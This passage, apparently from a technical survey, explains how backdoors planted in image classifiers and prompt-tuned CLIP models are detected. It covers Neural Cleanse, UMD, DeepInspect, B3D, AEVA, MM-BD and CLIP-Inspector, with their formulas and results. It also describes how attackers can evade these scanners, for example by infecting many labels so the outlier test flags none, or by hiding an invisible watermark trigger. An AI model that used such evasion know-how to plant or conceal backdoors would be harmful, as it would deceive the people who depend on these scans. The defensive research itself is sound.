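The verdict depends less on settings and random starts when the search can find the trigger from almost any starting point. According to Reese and colleagues, a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around triggered inputs, which makes the trigger easier to find with gradients.

Suppose that *d* measures how far a candidate patch is from the planted trigger, in some unit, and that the log-odds of the target label are

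$$z(d)=-5+10\,e^{-d^2/(2w^2)}$$

The exact trigger (*d* = 0) has log-odds of 5, or a probability of 99.3%, for any width *w*. The width determines how quickly the effect fades as the patch becomes less like the trigger.

If the search starts at *d* = 2 and *w* is 1, the log-odds rise at a rate of 2.7 per unit as the patch moves towards the trigger, so the gradient points clearly towards the trigger. If *w* is 0.25, the rate is about 0.000000000004, and any other influence on the patch, including the size penalty, will be stronger. Both triggers work equally well for an attacker, but the search is likely to find only the one with *w* = 1.

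When the change is slow, imperfect copies of the trigger also work. In this example, the probability of the target label stays above one half up to a distance of 1.18 when *w* is 1, but only up to 0.29 when *w* is 0.25. With the larger *w*, a mask with a few missing pixels or slightly wrong colours can still succeed, so there are more solutions for the search to find.

A real network has thousands of pixel values instead of one distance, so its surface is far more complicated. Still, the example shows that a small anomaly index can have two causes. The infected label may need a patch about as large as the other labels do, or it may have a small trigger that the search missed. If several starts return very different norms for the same label, the second cause is more likely, and a longer search with more starts is worth the time.

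### What to report about a scan

Another person can repeat a scan only if the report gives enough detail to run the same search on the same model. It should include:

- the exact model file and the version of the scanning code, with any changes to that code
- the value of λ if it is fixed, or its first value above 0 and the rule for adjusting it, whether the size penalty adds or averages the mask values, and any other penalties
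- the optimizer, learning rates, batch size, maximum number of iterations and stopping rule
- how the starting masks and patterns were chosen, the random seeds, the number of starts, and the rule for combining their results
- the number and source of the clean images, their preprocessing, and whether they include images of the target class
- which labels the scan covered and how the defender chose them
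- the mask norm for every label and start, and the patch's success rate both on the images used in the search and on new ones
- the formula for the anomaly index, the treatment of failed searches, and the threshold, including whether the defender chose it before seeing the results

The complete list of norms and success rates is especially useful because it lets a reader try a different threshold or leave out failed searches without rerunning the scan.

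## What happens when several labels carry backdoors?

Neural Cleanse compares a model's labels with one another, so it needs most of them to be clean. Wang and colleagues assumed they would be, but also tested models with many infected labels.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure how much bad data an estimate can tolerate by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the values that someone must replace to move the estimate as far as they like. Replacing a single value is enough for the mean, because one huge number can move it any distance. The median and the MAD break down at about one half. If someone replaces four values out of ten, the two middle values still lie within the range of the genuine ones, but with five replaced, one of the middle values can be a replacement. No estimate of this kind can do much better, because once most of the values are replacements, the numbers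 don't show which group is genuine.

The table continues the earlier ten-label example by replacing the smallest clean norms with those of infected labels.

| Infected labels | Their norms | Median | MAD | Index of the smallest norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 66.5 | 7 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 12, 13, 14 | 66.5 | 9.5 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 12 to 15 | 66.5 | 15 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 12 to 16 | 42 | 28.5 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 12 to 17 | 16.5 | 4 | 0.76 |

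With up to four infected labels, Neural Cleanse flags all of them. With five, the median trigger size falls between those of the infected and clean labels, so every label is about equally far from it and Neural Cleanse flags none. With six, the clean labels become the outliers, with anomaly indexes from 9.0 to 11.6, but Neural Cleanse ignores them because it flags only labels with unusually small triggers.

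A rule that flagged outliers on both sides of the median would flag the last model. It would also flag clean models in which a few searches had failed, and it would not help if all ten labels were infected, since there would be no clean labels to form a second group.

### The 2019 measurements

Wang and colleagues gave each infected label its own trigger, with colour patterns that didn't overlap, and infected more labels until they could no longer detect them using the anomaly index.

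| Dataset | Labels | Most infected labels detected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 43 | 8 | 18.6% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% |
| MNIST | 10 | 3 | 30.0% |
| PubFig | 65 | 24 | 36.9% |

The MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig models could learn a trigger for every label without losing accuracy. The average attack success rate dropped noticeably only on YouTube Face, once more than about 200 labels were infected. An attacker who expects a Neural Cleanse scan of a traffic-sign model could therefore plant a dozen backdoors and use only one. This takes more poisoned images, which someone might notice in the training data, but the defender in this setting never sees that data.

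The outlier score failed, but the trigger search still worked. On GTSRB, the inverted trigger for every infected label still had a smaller norm than the one for any clean label, and the inverted triggers still looked like the planted ones. When all 43 labels were infected, retraining the model to ignore all 43 inverted triggers cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that a cautious defender inspect the inverted triggers or repair every label regardless of its anomaly index. Inspection works well for planted squares but would be harder for triggers like those of the Trojan Attack. Repairing every label doesn't help a buyer decide whether to accept the model.

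### Why detection fails before one half

The median and the MAD can become meaningless at their breakdown point, but the outlier test can fail with far fewer infected labels, because even those affect both statistics.

Infected labels fill the bottom of the sorted list, which pushes the median down among the clean norms. They are also far from the median, so the MAD has to reach further into the clean labels to cover half of all the distances. If a share ε of the labels is infected, the median sits at this quantile of the clean norms:

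$$\frac{0.5-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

and a share 0.5/(1 − ε) of the clean norms must lie within one MAD of it. If the clean norms are normally distributed and there are many labels, this gives the following cutoffs for an index of 2:

| Share of labels infected | Cutoff, in standard deviations below the clean mean | Largest clean standard deviation that allows any flag, as a share of the mean |
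|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.0 | 50% |
| 10% | 2.4 | 41% |
| 20% | 3.1 | 32% |
| 30% | 4.2 | 24% |
| 40% | 6.7 | 15% |

The last column follows because a norm can't be negative. If 30% of labels are infected and the standard deviation of the clean norms is a quarter of their mean, the cutoff is below zero, so even a one-pixel trigger wouldn't be flagged.

This may explain why the limits differ so much between datasets. The GTSRB limit is about what we would expect if the infected norms were three standard deviations below the clean average. The PubFig limit roughly fits a gap of nearly six standard deviations. In the ten-label example, detection still works with four infected labels because the clean norms are unusually similar.

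Multiple backdoors are especially hard to detect in models with few labels. Suppose a five-label model has two infected labels with norms of 12 and 13, and three clean labels with norms of 65, 70 and 85. The median is 65, the smallest clean norm, and the MAD is 20, the full range of the clean norms. The smallest norm gets an anomaly index of 1.79, which is too low to be flagged, so both infected labels go undetected.

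Xiang and colleagues tested models with two infected labels in their 2022 paper on two-label models, using ten five-label subsets of CIFAR-10 and faint image changes as triggers. A MAD test on the trigger sizes flagged three of ten clean models, six of ten with one infected label, and two of ten with two infected labels, so it did no better than chance when two labels were infected.

The order-statistic test from Xiang's 2020 paper did even worse: its detections fell from ten out of ten to none. With five labels, the test sets aside only the four most extreme of its 20 scores. Two target labels infect eight pairs, so at least four infected scores remain in the distribution meant to represent clean pairs.

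Guo and colleagues planted two backdoors with different target labels in one GTSRB model and one ImageNet model. TABOR flagged both target labels in each model and no others. Neural Cleanse found no backdoor in the GTSRB model and flagged only uninfected labels in the ImageNet model. The second backdoor probably didn't cause these failures, since Neural Cleanse also missed most of the single-backdoor models in the same experiments, and two infected labels out of 43 move the cutoff only from 2.0 to about 2.2 standard deviations.

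### Several triggers for one label

An attacker can also plant several triggers that all lead to the same label. Only one label is then infected, so the comparison with the other labels still works. The shortcut argument gets a little stronger, because the smallest working patch can be no larger than the smallest planted trigger. Repairing the model is harder, because each search returns only one patch.

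Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers in a GTSRB model, using white 4 × 4 squares in the four corners, at the four edges and in the centre of the image. Each square sent more than 90% of images to the same target label. A single scan found one trigger, and repairing the model removed only that one. After three rounds of scanning and repair, all nine had success rates below 5%. The same procedure brought every trigger's success rate below 1% on MNIST, 5% on YouTube Face and 4% on PubFig.

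Three rounds can't have reconstructed nine triggers one at a time, so the repairs must have weakened some triggers that the search never found. That is plausible for nine identical squares, because a network may recognize them all in much the same way. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) found that even when models contained several different types of trigger, one type often activated the backdoor planted with another.

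Guo and colleagues planted two triggers for one label in another pair of models. Both TABOR and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoors, but each reconstructed only one of the two triggers. Defenders should therefore scan a model again after repairing it.

Alternatively, a defender can use the diversity loss of Hu and colleagues to search for several triggers before repairing the model. This may find triggers that look different from each other, but only if the search can represent them.

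Recent attacks mix different kinds of trigger. *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering* (2026) considers a classifier with many triggers for one label, including an invisible watermark. A patch search might find all the visible triggers and help remove them, but the label's norm could then look normal even though the watermark still works.

### Scoring each label separately

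When many labels are infected, the most direct remedy is to score each label against a fixed threshold instead of against the other labels. The transferability statistic of Xiang and colleagues, designed for two-label models, works this way. It measures how often a small change that moves one image to a label also moves other images there, and the threshold is always one half. For a model with more labels, the defender groups the images from all classes except *t* and checks whether a change that sends one of them to *t* also works on the others. Detection should then be no harder with ten infected labels than with one.

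The table shows the highest score of any label in models with up to three backdoors, each with its own target. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and STL-10 has ten classes of larger photographs.

| Dataset | Clean | One backdoor | Two backdoors | Three backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| STL-10 | 0.004 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

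Each entry came from only one model, but the result on the five-label subsets was equally good. The statistic detected all ten models with one backdoor and all ten with two, and flagged none of the ten clean models. The highest score shows that a model has a backdoor, but not whether every infected label passed the threshold.

All these multi-label tests used faint changes spread over all or part of the image. Patches may cause more false alarms. On clean two-label models, the Neural Cleanse patch search produced false alarms at a rate of about 5% per label. If each label in a larger model independently had the same chance of a false alarm, 40% of clean ten-label models and 89% of clean 43-label models would be flagged. The real rates are probably lower, because a patch that works on one image is less likely to work on images from many different classes. Xiang and colleagues suspect that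 the false alarms come from classes with a distinctive feature that fits into a small patch.

The statistic also relies on the search being slightly imprecise. The smallest change that carries one image over the boundary only just does so, and another image will almost never need exactly the same change. Xiang and colleagues prove that the chance that two images' changes each work on the other image falls to zero as the search approaches the exact minimum. By their formula, no label could then score above one half, with or without a backdoor. Real searches overshoot, so they can find a change similar to the planted trigger. If the trigger is no larger than the permitted overshoot, the score is exactly 1.

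The searches can take a lot of computation, which in the worst case grows with the cube of the number of labels. In practice they finish much sooner, and Xiang and colleagues needed only a few minutes for a two-label model. They also reduced the work on CIFAR-100 by using one image per class. Even with one image per class, 43 labels give 1,806 combinations of image and target, and most need several short searches.

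*CLIP-Inspector* avoids comparing labels in a simpler way. Its search has the same size limit for every label, so the success rate can serve as the score. The rate is typically high for backdoored labels and near zero for clean ones. This works only if the limit is loose enough to allow the trigger but tight enough to keep the search from succeeding on clean labels.

### One trigger with many targets

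So far, each infected label has had a trigger that works on images of every other class. An attacker can instead infect every label with a single trigger whose effect depends on the image, as in the BadNets model where the trigger caused each digit to be classified as the next one up.

In this case the outlier score fails, and the basic Neural Cleanse search also fails because the planted trigger sends only one class to each label. The defender has to search over pairs of source and target labels, as for other class-conditional backdoors.

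Searching by pairs also changes how many infected items there are to compare. These are the numbers for a ten-label model:

| Attack | Infected labels | Infected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One global trigger with one target | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| Three global triggers, each with its own target | 3 of 10 | 27 of 90 |
| A global trigger for every label | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 |
| One trigger that gives each class a different target | 10 of 10 | 10 of 90 |

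In the last case, all the labels are infected but nearly 90% of the class pairs are clean, so the infected pairs can again be compared with clean ones. However, clean models often contain a few pairs of classes that are naturally easy to confuse, and these look like outliers too.

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, deal with this by looking for pairs that share a trigger. Their method has four steps:

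1. Search for a trigger for every pair of source and target labels.
2. For any two pairs *a* and *b*, stamp the trigger found for *a* on images from *b*'s source class, and record the share that the model assigns to *b*'s target. Call this *T*<sub>ab</sub>.
3. Find a group of pairs whose triggers work on each other but not on pairs outside the group.
4. Test whether the triggers in that group are unusually small.

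Suppose one planted trigger makes the classifier label 3s as 7s and 5s as 2s. A good reconstruction of the trigger from the first pair should also make it label 5s as 2s. There is no reason to expect this from a natural patch that makes a 3 look like a 7.

For step 3, UMD looks for the group *A* that maximizes

$$\min_{a\in A}\frac{\sum_{b\in A,\,b\neq a}(T_{ab}+T_{ba})}{2(|A|-1)}\;-\;\max_{c\notin A}\frac{\sum_{a\in A}T_{ac}}{|A|}$$

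The first part is the average transfer between the group's worst-fitting pair and the rest. The second is the average transfer from the group to the pair outside the group that responds most. Each source class can appear only once, because a single trigger can't send the same class to two labels. The algorithm starts with the two pairs that transfer best, adds one pair at a time, and keeps the group with the highest value.

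Step 4 uses the reciprocals of the trigger sizes, so small triggers get large values. UMD takes the median and the MAD only from the pairs outside the group, which keeps the suspected pairs from distorting the standard used to judge them. It then measures how far the group's own median lies above that of the others. The threshold rises with the number of outside pairs *N*:

$$\theta=\Phi^{-1}\big(0.95^{1/N}\big)$$

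where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. If the group contains one pair per class, the threshold is 3.2 for ten labels and 4.0 for 43.

Finding the group was essential to avoiding false alarms. When Xiang and colleagues applied a MAD test directly to the trigger sizes of all pairs, it detected every backdoored CIFAR-10 model but also flagged all ten clean ones. Using transferability only as a second check on the flagged pairs still left six false alarms, compared with one for the full method.

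### Results and costs of UMD

Xiang and colleagues trained 280 backdoored models, each with one or more target labels, and ten clean models per dataset. Imagenette is a set of ten easily recognized ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Clean models flagged, Neural Cleanse / UMD | One target detected, Neural Cleanse / UMD | Several targets detected, Neural Cleanse / UMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 / 1 of 10 | 55% / 90% | 20–30% / 85–95% |
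| GTSRB | 1 / 1 of 10 | 85% / 95% | 25–35% / 80–100% |
| Imagenette | 1 / 2 of 10 | 85% / 90% | 5–30% / 75–100% |

On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged a smaller share of the multi-target models than of the clean ones, so its verdict was useless. (Two Imagenette settings had only ten models each, which can't produce the 5% and 15% reported for Neural Cleanse, so those figures are doubtful.)

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Neural Cleanse, because many of the triggers were faint X shapes across the whole image instead of patches, and UMD searched separately for each kind of trigger. But on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the one-target and multi-target models used the same mixture of triggers, and Neural Cleanse still did much worse on the multi-target models.

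K-Arm, the scanner that concentrates on the most promising labels, came closer to UMD, with an average across attacks that ranged from 74% to 87% depending on the dataset. But its threshold came from models whose status was already known. As Xiang and colleagues point out, a defender who had a clean model for the same task could use that model instead.

The required success rate can be too high for these attacks. The model has to recognize an image's class before it can choose that class's target, so the trigger will rarely succeed more often than the model classifies clean images correctly. The random all-to-all attacks with a patch worked on about 91% of CIFAR-10 images. Neural Cleanse normally requires 99%, which a search could reach only by finding something more than the planted trigger, while UMD required 90%.

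More clean images can also make UMD less reliable. A trigger that works on many images may contain ordinary features of the target class, which would make it transfer well between clean class pairs with the same target.

With a small change, UMD can also handle several global triggers. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 models with three triggers each, it repeated the grouping step five times per model and correctly identified 28 of the 30 triggers, but it also produced two false groups. It should have more trouble if nearly every label has its own global trigger, because most of the pairs used to estimate normal trigger sizes would be infected.

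When UMD detected a multi-target attack, it found an average of 65% to 100% of the infected pairs, depending on the dataset and the attack. Retraining CIFAR-10 models to ignore the triggers for the detected pairs reduced the average attack success rate to 11.2% or less and lowered average accuracy by at most 1.8 points.

The main drawback is the number of searches. On one graphics card, a scan took about 0.3 hours for CIFAR-10, 2.5 for GTSRB and 4.3 for Imagenette. YouTube Face has more than 1.6 million label pairs. If each pair took 14.6 seconds, as long as Neural Cleanse needed for one label of the YouTube Face model, searching them all would take about 278 days.

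### Later work

*DeBackdoor* (2025) also searches pairs of classes, but it ranks them by how often the best trigger succeeds instead of looking for unusually small triggers. It found that an attack was easier to detect when it planted many variations of a trigger for several targets, because finding any one of them is enough to show that the model has a backdoor. With Neural Cleanse, by contrast, each additional infected label makes the others harder to flag.

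Multi-target attacks have received much less attention than single-target ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* that these attacks resist current defences well, and that optimizing which class maps to which target raises their success rate by up to 28%.

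## Can triggers be recovered without gradients or without clean images?

Neural Cleanse needs a model's weights to compute gradients, and clean images to stamp its patches on. A defender may have only one of these. Someone who downloads a face recognizer has the weights but may have none of the images it was trained on. A hospital that pays for an online diagnosis service has its own images but can only submit them and read the predictions.

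A defender who has the model's weights (white-box access) can compute exact gradients, while one with black-box access can only submit images, called queries, and read the outputs. Some services return a probability for every label, while others return only the predicted label, which gives the defender much less information.

Papers sometimes use "black-box" loosely. A method that backpropagates through the model isn't black-box, because it needs the weights to work backwards through the layers and find how each pixel affects the loss.

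### DeepInspect makes its own images

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, scan a model without any clean images, in three steps:

1. For each label *t*, gradient descent changes an input until the model gives *t* a high probability. The results serve as substitute images. (The Trojan Attack makes its training images in much the same way.)
2. A second network, the generator *G*, learns to produce triggers. It takes random noise *z* and a label *t*, and outputs a change *G*(*z*, *t*) to add to an image. One generator covers all the labels.
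3. The scanner compares the sizes of the triggers for different labels and flags any that are unusually small. It computes the MAD only from values below the median, so a few very large triggers can't hide a small one.

The generator minimizes

$$L_{\text{trigger}}+\gamma_1 L_{\text{GAN}}+\gamma_2\max\big(0,\ \lVert G(z,t)\rVert_1-s\big)$$

*L*<sub>trigger</sub> is low when the changed images get label *t*. The last term penalizes a trigger only when its size exceeds a limit *s*. The middle term comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a second network learns to distinguish real images from generated ones. DeepInspect uses the classifier under inspection as that second network. The classifier was never trained to recognize generated images, so it isn't clear what this term adds.

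Chen and colleagues call their method black-box because it uses no information about the model's internals. But training the generator means computing

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_G}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x'}\cdot\frac{\partial x'}{\partial \theta_G}$$

where θ<sub>G</sub> are the generator's weights, *x′* is the changed image and *f* is the model's output. The middle factor is the model's gradient with respect to the pixels, and the paper gives no way to estimate it from queries. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, and Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, both make this objection. DeepInspect therefore removes the need for images but not for weights.

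In its first tests, DeepInspect correctly classified five backdoored models and their clean counterparts. It uses one generator for all labels, which saves time when there are many. DeepInspect was 9.7 times as fast as Neural Cleanse on a face recognizer with 2,622 labels, but Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times as fast as DeepInspect on MNIST, which has ten labels.

Chen and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse on the substitute images. On GTSRB, it missed white squares of 2 × 2, 12 × 12 and 16 × 16 pixels, whereas DeepInspect found every size tested. In its original tests, which used real images, Neural Cleanse detected squares up to 14 × 14. The substitutes may have caused the miss at 12 × 12, though differences in the model or search settings could also explain it. When Chen and colleagues gave both methods real images, the two methods performed about equally well.

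### Starting from noise

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, skip the substitute images. (They are a different group from the authors of Neural Cleanse.) Their data-free detector starts from any picture, even random noise, and looks for a small patch that strongly excites the neurons just before the model's final layers. It maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x')-\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1\qquad\text{with } w_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_i w_i=1$$

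where *r*<sub>i</sub> is the output of neuron *i* and *x′* is the picture with the patch. The search chooses the weights *w*<sub>i</sub> as well as the patch. For any given picture, the best choice puts all the weight on the most active neuron, so in effect the search looks for a patch that excites one neuron as much as possible.

This search has no target label, so the detector looks for one by measuring how much the patches raise each label's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, averaged over many starting pictures. A backdoor tends to create neurons that respond very strongly to the trigger and push the model towards the target label, so the logit for that label should rise far more than the others.

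Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on ten backdoored and ten clean models, using 1,000 starting pictures. When these pictures were random noise, the AUC was 0.99, though with so few models the true figure could be noticeably lower. The detector also depends on a strong backdoor, and the AUC fell to 0.70 when the attacker's trigger worked only 30% of the time.

The patches from backdoored models often showed the shape of the planted trigger, such as a cross or a triangle, but their colour and position could be wrong. Patches from clean models looked like noise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest the errors occur because convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole picture, so the same shape elsewhere can activate the same neurons. A defender can learn something about the trigger from such a patch, but can't assume that the patch would work as a trigger.

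The same paper describes a version for defenders with at least one clean image per class. For each label, it computes a single change that alters the predictions for all images from other classes, and a separate change for each image that makes the network assign it that label. If the label is infected, both kinds of change should exploit the backdoor and so produce similar activity inside the network. With two to five images per class, this detector correctly classified 82 of 85 backdoored models and 84 of 85 clean ones, compared with 48 and 54 for Neural Cleanse.

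Later tests of this version gave conflicting results. Guo, Li and Liu measured an AUC of at least 0.99 for it on every attack they tried. Wang, Xiang and colleagues, who developed MM-BD, found that this version flagged half of their clean CIFAR-10 models and detected at most a third of the BadNets ones. They blame its assumptions about the trigger's shape or colour. The detection threshold may also explain some of the difference, because AUC doesn't depend on one.

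### Estimating gradients from probabilities

A defender who can see only the output probabilities can calculate the Neural Cleanse objective for any mask and pattern, but not its gradient. They can still try random variations and see which ones lower the objective. B3D, the method from Dong and colleagues, does this systematically.

B3D gives each pixel a probability *g* of being in the mask, and searches for the best probabilities instead of a single best mask. Each *g* comes from an unrestricted number θ through the same tanh formula that Neural Cleanse uses. To estimate the gradient, B3D draws *k* random masks *m*<sub>1</sub> to *m*<sub>k</sub>, with every pixel either in or out, and calculates the loss *F* for each:

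$$\nabla_{\theta_m}\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}F(m_j,\,p)\cdot 2\,(m_j-g)$$

Here *p* is the current pattern. The formula makes a pixel more likely to be in the mask if including it tends to lower the loss. Suppose a pixel has *g* = 0.5, and the loss is 1 with the pixel in the mask and 3 without it. The two cases contribute 1 × 1 and 3 × (−1), which average to −1. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises θ, which makes the pixel more likely to be included.

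For the colours, B3D adds normally distributed noise ε<sub>j</sub>, scaled by σ, to the numbers θ<sub>p</sub> that determine the pattern:

$$\nabla_{\theta_p}\approx\frac{1}{k\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{k}F\big(g,\ g(\theta_p+\sigma\varepsilon_j)\big)\cdot\varepsilon_j$$

Adam then uses both estimates in the usual way, and B3D adjusts λ as Neural Cleanse does.

These estimates are noisy because every pixel changes at once and all the gradients are estimated from the same *k* loss values. Suppose the loss is about 3 and a pixel with *g* = 0.5 lowers it by 0.1. The true gradient for that pixel is −0.05, but with 50 samples the typical random error is about 0.42, more than eight times as large. The search works only because these errors mostly cancel over many steps.

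Dong and colleagues set *k* to 50, so each step requires 100 loss calculations, 50 for the mask and 50 for the pattern. Each calculation takes one query per image in a batch. With an illustrative batch size of 32 and 1,000 steps, one label would take 3.2 million queries, and scanning all 43 traffic signs would take about 138 million. That may be practical on the defender's own hardware but could be slow or expensive on a commercial service.

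A variant called B3D-SS also works without clean images. It starts with random images and uses queries to change them until the model assigns an equal number to each label. Without this balance, the model might already assign nearly all the images to one label. A tiny patch would then be enough to send the rest there, and that label would look infected even in a clean model.

Dong and colleagues tested both versions on hundreds of clean and backdoored models. The table shows the percentage of models each method classified correctly.

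| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 95.0 | 100 | 96.0 |
| TABOR | 95.5 | 100 | 95.0 |
| B3D | 97.5 | 100 | 96.0 |
| B3D-SS | 97.5 | 100 | 95.5 |

B3D did no worse here without exact gradients. Its masks, which include or exclude each pixel entirely, may even have helped, since Neural Cleanse often returns faint masks. But these backdoors were easy to find, as the perfect scores on GTSRB show, and a difference might appear with harder ones.

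### Working from labels alone

If the model returns only a label, most small changes to an image don't change that label, so the defender can't tell whether a patch is getting better. AEVA, the method from Guo, Li and Liu, avoids this problem by working at the boundary between two labels, where a tiny change to the image can change the label.

To check label *t*, AEVA takes a clean image of another class and mixes it with an image that the model already labels *t*. It adjusts the mixture until the model is on the point of switching. Then it adds *N* small random changes *u*<sub>i</sub>, records *S*<sub>i</sub> = 1 if the answer is *t* and −1 if it isn't, and estimates the direction towards *t* as

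$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(S_i-\bar S)\,u_i$$

where *S̄* is the average of the *S*<sub>i</sub>. Far from the boundary, all the answers are the same, every *S*<sub>i</sub> equals *S̄*, and the estimate is zero. Subtracting the average also reduces the random error.

AEVA uses these estimates to find a change that moves the image to *t*, with an L1 penalty to keep the change small. It does this for each image separately, rather than searching for one patch that works on all of them, and then checks how concentrated each change is. Guo, Li and Liu prove that in a linear model, the change falls almost entirely on the trigger's pixels if there are enough poisoned training images. For deep networks, they rely on experiments.

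The peak measures how concentrated the change is. It is the largest of the change's absolute values after they are scaled to add up to 1. On a greyscale image, a change spread evenly over a 4 × 4 trigger has a peak of 0.0625, while one spread evenly over all 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 image has a peak of about 0.001.

A single image isn't enough, because in a test on a backdoored CIFAR-10 model, 47% of the peaks for the infected label were no higher than those for clean labels. AEVA therefore takes the highest peak from several images. If the images were independent, six of them would all fail to reveal the backdoor only about 1% of the time (0.47⁶). This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because taking the highest peak also raises the values for clean labels. A label's final score is the sum of the highest peak from each of the other classes, and AEVA flags the label if its anomaly index is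 above 4. Guo, Li and Liu chose this threshold using other models they knew to be clean or backdoored.

They tested AEVA on 240 backdoored and 240 clean models per dataset, using 40 clean images per class. These are the AUCs for the BadNets attack:

| Method | What it needs from the model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.956 |
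| Few-image detector of Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Weights | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| AEVA | Predicted label | 0.930 | 0.973 | 0.988 |

These are impressive results for a method that uses only labels, but AEVA works less well on large triggers. On TinyImageNet, it stopped working once the trigger reached 14 × 14 pixels, about 5% of the image. A large trigger spreads the change over more pixels, which lowers the peak.

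AEVA isn't designed for faint triggers that cover the whole image. Guo, Li and Liu argue that such backdoors are impractical because they make the model too sensitive. They trained CIFAR-10 models with a whole-image watermark at 10% opacity as the trigger, then added slight random noise to ordinary images. The models misclassified 67.8% of the noisy images, compared with 0.2% for a normally trained model. A defender can run this test with very few queries, though an attacker could probably evade it by adding noisy images with correct labels to the training set.

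AEVA needs a very large number of queries. With ten possible target labels and 40 images from each of the other nine classes, there are 3,600 pairs of image and target. Each gradient estimate takes 200 queries, so one estimate per pair takes 720,000. For the 200 labels of TinyImageNet, the total is about 318 million, and each search may need several estimates.

### MM-BD detects a backdoor without finding a trigger

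MM-BD needs the model's weights but no clean images. For each label, it runs gradient ascent on the logits from 30 random-noise images and keeps the largest margin it finds between that label and the others. It then uses an order-statistic test to look for an outlier among these margins.

MM-BD can indicate that a model is probably backdoored and which label is the likely target, but not what activates the backdoor. The input it finds is not a trigger, because MM-BD never stamps a pattern on an image or checks whether one works on other images.

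Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect a large lead for the target label because the trigger looks the same in every poisoned image, while real birds or trucks vary. The network can therefore learn an exceptionally strong response to the trigger. They illustrate this with a linear classifier that gives the correct label of every training image a lead of at least τ. The attacker takes an image *x* of class *s*, adds a pattern *v* and relabels it *t*. If *g* is the logit, then

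$$g_s(x)-g_t(x)\ge\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_t(x+v)-g_s(x+v)\ge\tau$$

Since the logits are linear, adding the two inequalities gives

$$g_t(v)-g_s(v)\ge 2\tau$$

The trigger alone thus gives the target a lead of at least 2τ over class *s*, whereas an ordinary training image is guaranteed a lead of only τ. This makes the idea plausible but doesn't prove it, because both values are minimums, and an input optimized for a clean label could have a lead much larger than τ.

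The experimental evidence is stronger. The table shows the percentage of models that each method classified correctly. A backdoored model counted as correctly classified only if the method also named the right target.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 57 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets patch | 97 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, change to one pixel | 37 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, blended noisy patch | 33 | 100 |
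| GTSRB, clean | 67 | 90 |
| GTSRB, single-colour patch | 20 | 87 |
| TinyImageNet, clean | 30 | 100 |
| TinyImageNet, BadNets patch | 80 | 90 |

Each row covers 30 models, or ten for TinyImageNet. Neural Cleanse had only ten images per class on CIFAR-10 and one per class on the other datasets, far fewer than in its original tests, so the table probably understates how well it works with plenty of data. The comparison is still relevant for a defender with hardly any images.

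MM-BD was also about 11 times as fast on CIFAR-10 (27 seconds instead of 308) and 22 times as fast on TinyImageNet. It doesn't have to classify a set of images at every step or adjust a size penalty.

Like the data-free detector, MM-BD depends on a strong backdoor. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested it against an attack that plants the trigger only in images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. When the trigger worked 94% of the time, MM-BD detected all ten backdoored models. At 65% it detected six, and at 11% only one.

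A classifier can be repaired without recovering the trigger, but the repair needs some clean images. Wang, Xiang and colleagues limit how strongly each neuron can respond, choosing the lowest limits that leave the results on clean images almost unchanged. With 20 images per class, this reduced the success rate of a BadNets patch from 99.9% to 1.8% and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. A faint chessboard pattern still worked more than 99% of the time because it barely raised the neurons' activity above normal.

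### Unrelated images for CLIP

*CLIP-Inspector* (April 2026) uses real images unrelated to the model's task to scan CLIP models that an outside company has adapted by prompt tuning. Prompt tuning leaves CLIP's image and text networks unchanged and trains a small extra network that adjusts the written labels to suit each image. An attacker can put the backdoor in that small network, where scanners that examine the image network won't find it.

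The scanner needs the model's weights and 1,000 images. For each candidate label, it searches for a faint change to the images, going through them once in 32 steps. It then scores the label by combining the change's success rate on other images with the average loss during the search, both measured relative to the model's other labels. It flags the model as backdoored if the highest score is more than two standard deviations above the mean.

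The tests covered ten datasets, each with one clean model and four backdoored ones. CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of the 50 models, missing two backdoors and raising one false alarm. Its AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for the direct pixel search of Tao, Shen and colleagues. Most of the triggers were faint changes across the whole image, which suit CLIP-Inspector's search but not the other two methods.

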